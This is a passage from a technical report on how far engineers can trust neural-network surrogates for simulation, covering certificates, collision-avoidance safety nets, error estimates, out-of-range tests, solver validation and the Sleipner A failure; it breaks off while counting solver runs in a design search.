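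Training the network to reduce the energy error narrowed the intervals about tenfold. Forcing the original network's output onto the reduced basis narrowed them to between 0.16 and 4 times the impedance, which is still too wide to be useful. Dovelos had not tuned these networks. Another network worked on a uniform grid, and even the correct solution sampled on that grid received a uselessly wide interval. A wide interval can therefore come from either the grid or a bad prediction.

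An alternative bound lets the current violate charge conservation slightly and adds a penalty. With a current constructed with little computation, the penalty was so large that the bound was useless even for Dovelos's own accurate solution.

The study is a single-author preprint about one linear, steady problem with a round geometry. Five bugs and three programs are too few to estimate how often certificates catch errors in general, although the guarantee follows from the theorem. The checker, Dovelos's solver and the program that constructs missing currents share the code that locates the boundaries, so a mistake in that code would affect all three.

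The more serious limitation for the bracket is that the method bounds whole-field quantities, such as impedance, better than local ones. The bracket's counterpart to impedance is overall stiffness, but the engineer needs the peak stress at one corner, and the method gives no bound at a single point. When Dovelos bounded the average field in rings of tissue 0.25 mm wide, the intervals were typically 1.9% wide and at worst 18%, even with an accurate solver. With a surrogate's fields, the median widths were 3% to 139% inside the training range.

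A certificate also cannot show that the specification is wrong. If someone enters the load in the wrong unit, the checker certifies the answer to the wrong problem. But certificates can account for an uncertain material property. Dovelos blended 17 certificates to prove that at 1,000 volts the treatment would kill tissue to a depth of between 3.50 and 3.75 mm for every conductivity ratio from 1.7 to 3.75, given an assumed lethal field strength.

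*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) instead passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to find upper and lower limits on its output over the continuous domain, not only at grid points. This method requires the network's weights, which a commercial supplier may not want to disclose, whereas Dovelos's checker needs only the output.

### Safety nets for collision avoidance

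A safety net is useful when the correct output for every permitted input is already known and the only problem is storing it. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X takes its advice to pilots from a precomputed table. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while current flight computers have around half a gigabyte.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) released two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, one that advises pilots on climbing and descending and one that advises them on turning. For the vertical system, neural networks reduced storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and gave the correct advice 94.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, they might tell the pilot to fly towards the other aircraft.

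Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) add a table of exceptions in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center. They train networks on every entry of the original table and hold nothing back for testing, since the networks will never receive an entry that was not in their training data. Then they run the networks on all the entries and store the correct advice for each one the networks get wrong. In flight, the software checks the exception table first and uses a network only if it finds nothing there.

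| System | Entries in the original table | Networks correct | Exceptions stored | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | about 7,500 | 4.76 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | about 810,000 | 222.83 MiB |

A poor network makes the exception table longer, but the combined system still gives the right advice for every entry. An answer takes less than 50 microseconds on an ordinary processor, and the aircraft needs one answer per second.

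The guarantee holds only at the grid points of the table. The vertical system's grid has 65 relative altitudes spread over 16,000 feet, an average spacing of 250 feet. The software rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, whereas the original systems interpolate between neighbouring entries, so the two can give different advice. An earlier version of the method, from 2021, covered the space between grid points by proving agreement over whole boxes of situations, but it needed 304,000 boxes for a problem with fixed aircraft speeds and a single time to closest approach.

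Julian and Kochenderfer had tolerated wrong entries and asked whether they could do harm. They calculated every way an encounter could unfold within assumed limits on how sharply the aircraft manoeuvre, and proved that none led to a near collision. For the vertical system, they assumed the other aircraft flies level.

Real collision-avoidance tables are much larger than the one Christensen and colleagues used. Their version has 53,792 situations, and they estimate that each part of the full horizontal system has about 1.2 billion. They describe their work as a demonstration of the method.

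Most surrogates have no such table. A table for the bracket, with six inputs and 20 values of each, would need 64 million solver runs, at a cost of 12.8 billion euros.

### Nonlinear problems

Most manufacturing processes are nonlinear. Sheet metal yields and slides against the die, and molten plastic thickens as it cools. Prager and Synge's theorem does not apply to such problems, and no finite table can list every shape a designer might draw. Critics can fairly ask how much of the view still holds without these guarantees.

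| Check | What it guarantees | What it needs | Nonlinear problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Nothing about the answers it accepts | Training data or a measure of disagreement, and a fallback | Works, still without a guarantee |
| Outside calculation | The design satisfies the stated equations | A formula or program cheaper than the solver | Works where such a formula exists |
| Certificate | The interval contains the true value for the stated model | Two fields that satisfy the constraints exactly | Works only where theory provides a bound |
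| Safety net | Agreement with the reference table at every grid point | A complete table that is correct | Works if the table is small enough |

A bracket designed to stay below its yield stress behaves almost linearly, provided its deflections are small and no surfaces come into or out of contact. Prager and Synge wrote their theorem for this kind of elastic body, although Dovelos's checker does not yet handle three-dimensional parts. Similar bounds exist for nonlinear problems in which the true solution minimises a convex energy, one with a single lowest point. Dovelos gives the example of a material that conducts better in a stronger field. A bound that assumes a single solution cannot apply to a panel that can buckle to either side.

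For most forming, casting and moulding processes, only gates are available today. They help with nonlinear behaviour. In Lakshmanan and Chopra's tests, the gate roughly halved the surrogate's remaining error. But the only evidence that a gate lets few bad predictions through is its record in past tests, which is again evidence about an average. A firm that relies on a gate for a sheet-forming surrogate would therefore have to qualify the gate as well as the surrogate.

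## Do test scores and error estimates reveal a wrong prediction?

A firm that qualifies a surrogate relies on its test errors, and a firm that uses a gate relies on an estimate of the error in each prediction. Engineers who want decisions to be based on the solver's results trust neither. Who is right depends on how often these numbers are low when a prediction is wrong.

### When the average error is low and the answer is wrong

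Developers often score a predicted field by its relative error:

relative error = √[Σ(predicted − true)²] / √[Σ(true)²]

The sums run over all points of the part. A perfect surrogate scores 0, and one that predicted zero everywhere would score 1. Squaring gives large errors more weight than a plain average does, but a small region still counts for little. The earlier surrogate was 15% too low at 100 of the bracket's 100,000 nodes. If those nodes carry 250 MPa and the rest 50 MPa, its relative error is 2.3%, which most developers would be happy with. For a bracket whose true peak is 290 MPa, the same 15% error would give a prediction of 246.5 MPa, and the engineer would accept the bracket.

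Prediction errors at individual points affect drag less than peak stress, because drag adds up the forces over the whole surface and errors of opposite sign cancel. In the NVIDIA study *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict air pressure and friction on fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail. On new fastbacks, a plain network had a pressure error of 23% but a drag error of only 4.4%. How well the errors cancel is partly luck. Another network predicted both pressure and friction more accurately, but its drag error was 6.0%.

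In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) adapted a network trained on one family of cars to SUVs, using ten new simulations. The adapted network predicted pressure and friction more accurately than the same type of network trained on those ten simulations alone, but its drag error was nearly three times as large. Ranking surrogates by their error on fields such as pressure and friction can therefore mislead a firm that cares about drag. *CarBench* (2025) ranks eleven types of surrogate on car aerodynamics but does not evaluate drag or lift.

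Peak stress is a maximum, so errors elsewhere in the part cannot cancel an error at the corner. The engineer can at least look for an error there by comparing predicted and computed peak stress in every test case, which requires no extra solver runs.

### Test cases that resemble the training cases too closely

A developer can measure the right quantity and still get a score that overstates a surrogate's accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics Laboratory?*, studied surrogates for chips that make tiny droplets by pushing liquids through narrow channels. In an automated laboratory, such a surrogate proposes channel sizes and flow rates that should give a target droplet diameter, and an instrument then measures the result. Zhang, an independent researcher, used published measurements and ran no experiments.

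The main dataset has 868 measurements. Zhang trained the same kind of surrogate, built from decision trees, and changed only how the test cases were chosen:

| Test cases | Average error in diameter |
|---|---|
| Random 20% of the measurements | 5.3% |
| No exact combination of inputs shared with training | 5.7% |
| No chip geometry shared with training | 11.7% |
| 64 measurements from other publications | 11.0% |

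In the random tests, 99.5% of the test geometries also appeared in the training data, so the surrogate mostly had to predict results for familiar chips with a different flow rate or liquid. When Zhang held back whole geometries, the error ranged from 6.4% to 23.6% over 30 splits, so a single test of this kind also gives only a rough estimate of the error.

Random tests can also lead a firm to choose the wrong type of surrogate. On a second dataset, a Gaussian process was the best of six types in random tests, with an error of 3.7%, but its error was 16.6% on surfactants (soap-like additives) that were missing from the training data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, came fourth in the random tests with an error of 5.3%, but was the best on unseen surfactants, at 9.1%.

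### Generator models inside a power-grid simulator

Some errors appear only when other calculations depend on the surrogate. Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) examined this for electricity grids in *Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation*. A simulator calculates how generators respond to a disturbance by solving equations jointly for every machine and the network that connects them. Ellinas and colleagues trained neural networks to replace the equations of one generator, in versions with two, four and six state variables. The current from the surrogate affects the grid's voltages, which affect the other machines.

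Suppose this current is never wrong by more than *ε*. Ellinas and colleagues prove that after a time *T* the error in the simulated state is at most

*L* × *K* × (e^(*αT*) − 1)/*α* × *ε*

*K* measures how strongly the grid's voltages react to a wrong current, and *L* measures how strongly the machine's motion reacts to a wrong voltage. The rate *α* describes how fast an existing deviation grows. If *α* is positive, the limit grows exponentially with simulated time. A stand-alone test of the surrogate can measure *ε*, but *K* and *α* depend on the surrounding grid.

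In one experiment, the same artificial error was added to a generator's current in a strong grid and in a weak one. The largest current error was about 0.020 in both, but the largest deviation in the simulation was 0.0078 in the strong grid and 0.0180 in the weak one, 2.3 times as much. The experiment isolates the influence of the grid, but it involved no trained network, so the factor of 2.3 does not measure how far a real surrogate would go wrong.

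They searched for the conditions where the trained networks made the largest errors, using 100 simulated cases per generator model. Searches that moved towards larger errors found worse cases than random sampling did, though a search of 100 cases cannot guarantee finding the worst one. The worst error shrank substantially when they narrowed the permitted range of conditions, so the largest errors probably lay near the limits of the operating range. They suggest that these stressed conditions are harder to learn because some quantities change much faster than others.

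The networks' training also penalised violations of the generator's equations, but the remaining violation, called the residual, was an incomplete warning of wrong predictions. For the six-variable model, the residual rose in short bursts around rapid changes, while the error in the predicted state built up over time and became visible even when the residual was not large. Similarly, a clock that loses only one second a day is six minutes slow after a year. Ellinas and colleagues consider the surrogates promising for restricted operating ranges but do not yet see them as general replacements for the generator equations.

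### What a conformal interval guarantees

An engineer can also turn past errors into an error band for each new prediction. For the bracket, the engineer runs the solver on 99 brackets outside the training set and sorts the surrogate's 99 errors by absolute size. The 95th smallest error, about 20 MPa if the errors follow the usual normal distribution, becomes the half-width of the band. The band is called a split conformal interval because the method splits the calibration cases from the training cases.

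To see why it works, add the unknown error of the next bracket to the list. If that bracket comes from the same population as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It falls within the band if it takes one of the first 95 places, so the chance is 95%. With *n* calibration errors and a permitted miss rate *α*, the engineer uses the error in place

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

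The argument holds for any shape of error distribution, including a heavy-tailed one, but ruling out rare errors still takes many calibration cases. A solver check starts to pay for itself at a miss rate of 0.4% for prototype failures and 0.004% for field failures. These rates need at least 249 and 24,999 calibration cases respectively, and with those minimum numbers the half-width is the largest error in the list.

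The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 brackets the engineer might have drawn. For any one set, the actual coverage will usually lie between 90% and 98%, and it has a 44% chance of being below 95%. Ellinas and colleagues found that coverage fell below the target when they used few calibration cases. A more cautious version of the method gave wider but more reliable bands.

Like the error rate in a qualification test, coverage is an average over different kinds of bracket. If the band covers 99% of ordinary brackets but only 59% of those with a very tight corner, and one bracket in ten has such a corner, the average is still 95%. That average applies to brackets drawn at random, not to one that a search selected for its low prediction. In the earlier search among 1,000 equally good brackets, the winner's prediction was 32 MPa too low on average, so a band of 20 MPa would almost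 never contain the winner's true stress.

The guarantee does not hold when new cases come from a different population. Zhang's 90% intervals covered 91% of test cases from the main dataset but only 55% of the measurements from other publications. In a stricter test, Zhang withheld all 87 measurements for one surfactant until after fixing the predictions, and the intervals covered 45% of them. A simple range check did not flag these cases because every input was within the range of the training data, but the surfactant had changed how the droplet diameter depended on those inputs. In Dovelos's tests outside the training range, conformal intervals missed the true value all 14 times.

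Calibrating on harder cases improves coverage but widens the intervals. When Zhang took the calibration errors from chip geometries outside the training data, coverage on the other publications rose from 52% to 85%, but the average interval widened from 34 to 90 micrometres, about the diameter of a typical single droplet in the data. Zhang also tried giving more weight to calibration cases that resembled the new ones, but every interval for the other publications became infinitely wide, which is a correct response but amounts to making no prediction.

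### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

A basic conformal band has the same width for every bracket. To make it wider for difficult brackets, the engineer can divide each past error by an estimate of that case's difficulty before ranking the errors. The engineer then multiplies the scaled error chosen from the ranking by the new bracket's difficulty estimate. Ensembles and Gaussian processes can supply these estimates.

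An ensemble does so through the disagreement between its networks, as in the gates described earlier. A Gaussian process treats the stresses in two brackets as correlated, and more strongly so the more alike the brackets are. If the engineer has solved one bracket, and the new bracket has correlation *k* with it, the estimated standard deviation for the new bracket is

*σ* × √(1 − *k*²)

where *σ* is the spread of stresses before any solver run. With *σ* = 20 MPa and *k* = 0.9, the estimate is 8.7 MPa. For a bracket unlike the solved one, with *k* = 0, it is 20 MPa. The estimate cannot rise above that however strange the bracket is, although the real error can. And once the engineer has fixed *σ* and the rule for *k*, the estimate depends only on the inputs. If the stress changes in an unexpected way while the inputs look familiar, the estimate stays low.

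Tangsali and colleagues compared three methods of estimating the error in predictions about cars: a Gaussian process attached to a neural network, an ensemble of five networks, and dropout, in which one network makes 20 predictions with different parts randomly switched off. They trained all three on 3,252 fastbacks and tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (cars with a separate boot) and 100 estates. The coverage figures below are for individual points on the car's surface.

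| | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of nominal 95% bands, fastbacks | 90% | 51% | 68% |
| The same after rescaling | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage after rescaling, estates | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Rise in pressure error, fastbacks to estates | 24% | 18% | 35% |
| Rise in estimated uncertainty | 4% | 3% | 11% |
| Chance that an estate gets a higher estimate than a fastback | 72% | 65% | 88% |
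| Chance that a notchback does | 51% | 45% | 56% |

The uncertainty bands from dropout and the ensemble were much too narrow, but scaling them by constant factors fitted on 100 other fastbacks corrected this. None of the methods distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks better than chance. That did little harm here because the pressure error was only 4% to 5% higher on notchbacks. For estates, the estimated uncertainty grew far less than the error. The Gaussian process had good initial coverage mainly because a separate term had learned the typical size of errors. The part of its uncertainty based on similarity to the training cars was only about a tenth as large as the total.

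All three methods were fairly good at showing where on a car the prediction was poor, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.73 between estimated and actual error. They were of little use for drag, because they did not consistently identify the cars with the largest drag errors, and differences between the estimates cannot reveal that a surrogate underestimates drag by the same amount on every car. The drag uncertainty also depends on how the engineer calculates it. Treating errors at different surface points as independent made the ensemble's drag uncertainty 15 to 22 times smaller than calculating drag separately for each network and comparing the results.

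Zhang's comparison includes a quantile forest, which bases its intervals on the spread of training values in similar cases. The table shows the share of true droplet diameters that fell inside the nominal 90% intervals before any rescaling. A double droplet is one droplet inside another.

| Test | Gaussian process | Ensemble | Quantile forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 86% | 40% | 91% |
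| New chip geometries | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Other publications | 73% | 33% | 78% |
| Unseen surfactants | 70% | 27% | 83% |
| Trained on single droplets, tested on double | 96% | 33% | 53% |
| Trained on double droplets, tested on single | 65% | 0% | 7% |

The Gaussian process's intervals contained the correct value for 96% of double droplets, but they averaged 49 micrometres wide, while the median droplet diameter was 35 micrometres. Intervals that wide would hardly help anyone choose a design. The ensemble was the best method at recognising estate cars in the car study and the worst here, so a firm can't choose a method by its reputation.

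### Tests on unseen shapes and conditions

Outside the training range, predictions varied from slightly less accurate to useless. The percentages for cars and wings are relative errors over a field, and the others are average errors in a single size.

| Prediction | In range | Out of range | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on cars (Nerrise and colleagues) | 4% | 73% to 104% | Car type, solver and flow conditions |
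| Pressure on cars (Tangsali and colleagues) | 23% | 30% | Estates instead of fastbacks |
| Airflow around wing sections (Tangsali and colleagues) | 8.5% | 15% | Angle of the wing to the air |
| Droplet diameter (Zhang) | 5.3% | 11.7% | Chip geometry |
| Droplet diameter, second dataset (Zhang) | 3.2% | 19.8% | Surfactant |
| Liposome size (Zhang) | 39% | 240% | Laboratory |

Nerrise and colleagues, from Siemens and Stanford, tested five surrogates trained on 436 simulations of one family of notchbacks. The test cases were other road cars, quarter-scale SUVs and two kinds of simplified blunt body. The table shows results for Transolver, one of the five, but all five had pressure errors of at least 58% on every new dataset. Predicting zero pressure everywhere would give an error of 100%. The datasets also differ in solver, turbulence model, scale and air speed, so shape alone probably does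 not explain these errors.

A check based on a car's shape would have missed much of the error. Nerrise and colleagues measured the average distance from points on one car to the nearest points on another. Held-back cars from the original family were typically 0.018 body lengths from the closest training car, and the other road cars were typically 0.020 away. Yet Transolver's error on those other road cars was 102%. The measure was also coarse. By a rough calculation, two random samples of 1,024 points from the same car would be about 0.02 body lengths apart. A finer measure might distinguish the shapes, but it would not detect a different air speed.

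Retraining Transolver on ten simulations of the new road cars cut its error on them to 20%, but raised its error on the original family from 4% to 35%. Mixing old simulations into the retraining kept the error on the original family to about 10%.

For the wing sections, the Gaussian process was good at flagging unfamiliar angles but poor at estimating how large the errors there would be. Its similarity-based estimate was higher for a case with an unfamiliar angle than for one with a familiar angle 91% of the time. After Tangsali and colleagues calibrated its full error estimate on familiar angles, the actual errors at unfamiliar angles were typically 4.7 times the estimated standard deviation.

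Zhang's distance screen gave a useful but crude warning of wrong predictions. It kept 26 of the 64 measurements from other publications. Predictions were within 10 micrometres of the measured value for 24 of those 26, compared with 38 of the full 64. However, the screen kept every measurement from two publications and none from the other two, so these results don't show whether it can separate good predictions from bad ones within a single publication.

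Wrong predictions were easier to catch for liposomes, tiny fatty bubbles that can carry drugs. Zhang trained the surrogate on samples from a laboratory in Latina and tested it on 57 from Rome. The Rome samples all used a salt solution that was rare in the training data, and a range check rejected two-thirds of them. The surrogate also predicted negative sizes for 22 samples, an obvious error.

### Which warnings work for which failures

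| Failure | Useful warning | Poor warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate field, wrong peak stress or drag | Error in the quantity of interest, case by case | Average field error |
| Good score on near-copies of training cases | Test on whole shapes or materials held back from training | Random test set |
| Inputs far from the training data | Range check, distance or Gaussian process, used as an alarm | Width of the error band |
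| Familiar inputs, changed behaviour | Measurements or solver runs under the new conditions | Anything computed from the inputs alone |
| Small errors that build up | Full-length run inside the simulator | Stand-alone score, or residual at one moment |
| The same bias in every prediction | Comparison with the solver, or with measurements | Spread of an ensemble |
| Design chosen for its low prediction | Solver run or certificate for that design | Conformal interval |

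These results support qualifying a surrogate for repeated, well-defined uses, where the engineer can draw test cases from the same population as future ones. They also support using gates to catch unfamiliar inputs, but give little reason to trust the error estimate for a case the gate has flagged. Engineers who insist on a solver run have the stronger evidence when a new design is at the edge of past experience.

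A change that leaves the inputs looking familiar is the hardest to catch. For example, a batch of sheet metal may harden differently when the forming surrogate has no input for hardening. A few results from the new conditions can reveal the problem and help correct it. Zhang replayed 107 such changes with published data, retraining the surrogate on up to 20 measurements from the new conditions. The error fell to within 1.25 times its development level for 94% of new chemistries and 90% of new laboratories, although a strict rule about measurement noise reduces the 94% to 27%. The error fell that far for only 40% of new devices, the closest counterpart to a new bracket shape.

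## How far can the classical solver itself be trusted?

A solver run reveals a wrong prediction only if the solver is right. All three views rely on a solver, whether to choose among the finalists, to supply the test cases for a qualification, or to take over when a gate rejects a prediction. If that solver underestimates every peak stress by 5%, a bracket with a calculated peak stress of 240 MPa actually reaches about 253 MPa, and neither a surrogate trained on the solver's results nor a second run of the same solver will reveal the error.

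### Where solver errors come from

Some of the solver's error comes from the mesh, and this error varies between designs. About nine 1 mm elements fit around an inner corner of 6 mm radius, but only about three fit around one of 2 mm radius. The solver will probably understate the stress more at the tighter corner, so a surrogate trained on these runs will make tight corners look safer than they are.

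Wrong inputs cause errors on any mesh. If the engineer enters a load 10% too low, the stress in an elastic bracket comes out 10% too low. If the model holds the bolted face rigidly while the real joint slips a little, the peak stress may appear in the wrong place.

The equations can also leave out physics that matters. For example, metal heats up when it deforms quickly, which affects its strength, and a model without heat will miss this. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) describes a series of contests in which teams predict how a metal part will tear before they see the test results. In the first two contests, teams had trouble fitting material models to limited data, choosing boundary conditions and including effects such as this heating.

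### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the concrete base of the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A into a fjord so that the deck could be floated over it. The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 large cells. Small triangular spaces between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with water, so their walls had to withstand the water pressure. About 5 metres short of the planned depth, a tricell wall failed. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. Nobody was injured. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the cost of the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million. The design firm had hired Collins and Vecchio to study the failure.

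The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements. The computed shear forces, which tend to slide one part of a wall past the next, were only 53% of the correct values at the place that failed, according to *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991), a report on the operator's investigation.

They had also overestimated the wall's strength. It failed under about 65 metres of water, but the design code's shear rules predicted failure at 120 metres, above the 105 metres needed for a safety factor of 1.5. Statoil concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint between the walls needed its own detailed analysis. After the accident, a more detailed computer model by Collins and Vecchio's group predicted failure at 62 metres, though the group already knew the real figure.

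The design software checked several thousand locations under several hundred loads and picked out the critical ones, which the engineers could then check by hand. Because of the two errors, it did not pick out the ends of the tricell walls. The project's formal quality assurance did not catch the errors either. An engineer who refines the solver's mesh only where a surrogate predicts high stress runs a similar risk of missing a critical location.

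A hand calculation would have caught the wrong shear force. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by an association for engineering simulation, works through a simplified tricell whose walls span 5 metres. Water presses evenly on the wall, and by symmetry each end carries half the force:

shear per metre of height = pressure × 5 m / 2

At 65 metres of water this comes to about 1.6 meganewtons, whatever the stiffness of the concrete. The engineers who designed the replacement worked by hand, using methods from the slide-rule era. They had finished the design and the builders had put up most of the structure before the corrected computer results were ready.

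A finer mesh would have shown the designers that their first mesh was too coarse, but it would not necessarily have given them the right shear force. Using distorted elements like the original ones, NAFEMS found a shear force that was wrong by 48% at the point where the program calculated it, and by 62% if the engineer used that value for the end of the wall. The computed shear rose as the mesh became finer. But the end of the wall meets a sharp corner, where the idealised stress is infinite. Even on the finest mesh, adding up the stresses just left or just right of the end gave shear forces that differed by about 20% of the true value. Adding up the forces at the mesh's nodes gave the exact shear on every mesh, including the coarsest, so the engineer could get a right or a wrong answer from the same solver run depending on which method they used.

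### What a mesh study can show

In a mesh convergence study, the engineer solves the same problem on successively finer meshes and watches how the result changes. Suppose elements of 4, 2 and 1 mm give peak stresses in the bracket of 228, 240 and 246 MPa. All three are below the limit of 250 MPa, but the first refinement added 12 MPa and the second added 6. If each further halving adds half as much as the one before, the stress will approach 252 MPa, which is above the limit.

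Engineers describe this trend by its observed order,

*p* = ln[(*f*₃ − *f*₂) / (*f*₂ − *f*₁)] / ln *r*

where *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are the results on the fine, medium and coarse meshes and *r* is the refinement factor, here 2. For the bracket, *p* = 1. The grid convergence index then gives an error band around the finest result:

band = *F* × |*f*₂ − *f*₁| / (*r*ᵖ − 1)

*F* is a safety factor. *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* (Kirsch, Rider and Fathi, 2024) sets it to 1.25 when the observed order is within 10% of the theoretical one, and to 3 otherwise. If the theoretical order for the bracket's elements is 2, the factor is 3 and the band is 18 MPa either side of 246. With a factor of 1.25, it would be 7.5 MPa either side. In Dovelos's tests, the band that narrowly failed to include the true impedance used 1.25, although the observed order did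 not match the theoretical one.

The band is meaningless where the stress keeps growing as the elements shrink, as it does at a perfectly sharp corner.

A mesh study doesn't test whether the equations and inputs are right. If the engineer enters a load of 8 kilonewtons instead of 12, the three results become 152, 160 and 164 MPa. The observed order is still 1, and the trend now points to 168 MPa, which looks safe. Dovelos had shown with five planted bugs that "a solver of the wrong equations converges just as well".

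Firms also tend to do the study on one representative part. When a surrogate's training set contains hundreds of shapes, the engineer should repeat the study on the most extreme ones, especially the bracket with the tightest corner.

### Comparing a solver with measurements

Only a measurement can show whether the equations and inputs fit the real part. ASME's standard for fluid flow and heat transfer defines the comparison error as

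*E* = *S* − *D*

where *S* is the simulated value and *D* the measured one. Part of *E* may come from the mesh, the inputs or the measurement, so the engineer combines their uncertainties, each stated at 95% confidence:

*U*_val = √(*U*_num² + *U*_input² + *U*_D²)

The error caused by the model itself should then lie between *E* − *U*_val and *E* + *U*_val. When a surrogate makes the prediction, Kirsch and colleagues add a fourth term, *U*_surr², under the square root.

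They applied this to the NACA 0012, a standard symmetrical wing section. They computed its lift and drag with the solver Ansys Fluent at three Reynolds numbers (which combine speed, size and viscosity) and at angles from −10° to 10°, then trained a small neural network on the results. Wind tunnel data supplied *D*. The mesh uncertainty was generally below 0.001 for the drag coefficient and 0.01 for the lift coefficient. They estimated the measurement uncertainty from the differences between two nearly identical tunnel readings, which were at most 0.0002 in drag and 0.004 in lift. A fault in the tunnel that affected both readings would not show up in these differences.

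With the mesh uncertainty at the top of its usual range, the validation uncertainty for drag is

√(0.001² + 0.0002²) ≈ 0.0010

and for lift it is about 0.011. Because the formula squares each term, the largest dominates, and a more precise tunnel would hardly change the result for drag.

To estimate *U*_surr, they trained the network 100 times and took the gap between its highest and average prediction at each angle. This gap was nearly always below 10%. For a drag coefficient of 0.01, chosen here for illustration, 10% is another 0.001, and the uncertainty rises to

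√(0.001² + 0.0002² + 0.001²) ≈ 0.0014

Suppose the solver and the surrogate both predict 0.0115 where the tunnel gives 0.0100, so that *E* is 0.0015. The solver's model error then lies between about 0.0005 and 0.0025, and the surrogate's between 0.0001 and 0.0029. The surrogate's range comes closer to zero only because its prediction is less certain. An engineer should therefore check the size of *U*_val before relying on a small *E*.

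The gap between repeated trainings also does not reflect any bias that all 100 networks share. Kirsch and colleagues did not estimate the input uncertainty, although they note that it could be significant. Much of the experimental data fell outside their bands.

Compared with the wind-tunnel measurements, the errors were below 20% over most of the range and usually too large for the estimated uncertainties to explain. The surrogate's error followed the solver's closely, so most of it came from the solver. At some angles the surrogate was closer to the measurements than the solver was, but only because its own small error happened to offset part of the solver's. In cross-validation, the surrogate's typical error in lift was about 0.0006, roughly a twentieth of the validation uncertainty. Training on more runs of the same solver would have improved the test score without bringing the predictions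 noticeably closer to the measurements. Correcting for the solver's known bias, as the paper suggests, would help more.

### When experts simulate the same case

*Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on how much the answer depends on who runs the solver. It compares results from 18 groups that simulated the same underground storage of carbon dioxide. The organisers prescribed the geometry, the rock properties and the injection schedule, and four likely participants checked the draft description for ambiguities. The groups also discussed early results at two workshops before the final deadline, which should have made their answers more alike.

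The results still differed, most visibly in the effects of heat, in how water containing dissolved gas mixed with the water below, and at the boundaries between rock types. They also depended strongly on the grid. Yet the groups' reported settings, such as grids and numerical methods, explained less than half of the differences. Nordbotten and colleagues conclude that unreported human choices in setting up, running and reporting the simulations mattered at least as much. They infer this from the differences that the reported settings could not explain, some of which may be due to plain mistakes.

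Unlike that comparison, the third Sandia challenge tested blind predictions against a measurement. Twenty-one teams from 14 institutions predicted how a 3D-printed steel bar with channels and an internal cavity would deform and break. They received tensile tests of samples from the same build and scans of the bars, but not the outcome. The teams chose their own material models, fracture criteria and programs, and any of these choices could make their answers differ. Kramer and colleagues report that predictions in the earlier challenges, on conventionally made alloys, were already inconsistent with one another. Seven of the 21 entries came from one university class that shared some information, so the entries were not fully independent.

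Blind predictions can also be good. *Calibration and Validation of a Phase-Field Model of Brittle Fracture* (2024) reports one for a cracking specimen, using a model first calibrated on other tests. The predicted peak force was 2.5% below the measured average, and the predicted displacement at that force was 13% too high. This result makes blanket distrust of solvers hard to defend, although one published success does not show how the other entrants did.

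Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than agreement with a test. Hetmann and Mockett (2026), in *A joint error metric for scoring CFD against wind tunnel data*, propose measuring the error of car aerodynamics simulations in units of the spread among participants' results. A typical score well above 1 would mean that the participants' results are closer to each other than to the wind tunnel measurements, perhaps because the participants all use similar turbulence models.

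This matters for firms that train surrogates on old simulations. An archive built by twenty engineers reflects each one's habits in setting up meshes, bolts and loads. Unless someone recorded those habits, the surrogate cannot separate their effect on the results from the effect of real differences between brackets.

### What makes a solver trustworthy

A firm has grounds to trust a particular program when particular people run it with stated settings, on the kinds of part for which physical tests have confirmed the results. For the bracket, the settings would include the type of element, the minimum number of elements around the inner corner and the rule for reading off the peak stress. A second engineer could build a model from the same drawing without seeing the first, which is a cheap way to find out how much the user matters. Strain gauge tests should include thin walls and tight corners,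 as well as the comfortable middle of the range. (Formal standards for the credibility of simulations ask for evidence of this kind.)

There are still few public tests of solvers for manufacturing processes. *AM Bench 2025 Challenge Submissions and Awards*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists 86 submissions on 3D printing from 24 groups, but only six of them predicted how far the baseplate under a printed part would bend. A firm that wants to rely on a solver to predict distortion will probably have to check it against measurements of its own parts.

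The acceptance limit should account for the results of such tests. The qualified bracket surrogate had an allowance of 30 MPa, which covered only its difference from the solver. If strain gauges show that the solver underestimates stress by up to 12 MPa, the highest acceptable prediction drops from 220 to 208 MPa, unless the 250 MPa limit already includes a margin for solver error. If the firm switches from steel to a cast aluminium alloy, the old tests no longer show that the solver is accurate, even with the same program, mesh rules and engineers. Running the solver in place of the surrogate would then remove the surrogate's error but not an error in the new material data.

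## When does keeping the solver in the loop save time?

Training and checking a surrogate both take solver runs. If together they take as many runs as the surrogate replaces, the firm saves no runs and adds a source of error.

### Counting solver runs in a design search

Suppose an engineer wants results for *N* brackets, trains a surrogate on *M* solver runs, and sends a fraction *d* of the brackets back to the solver. The total is

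solver runs = *M* + *d* × *N*

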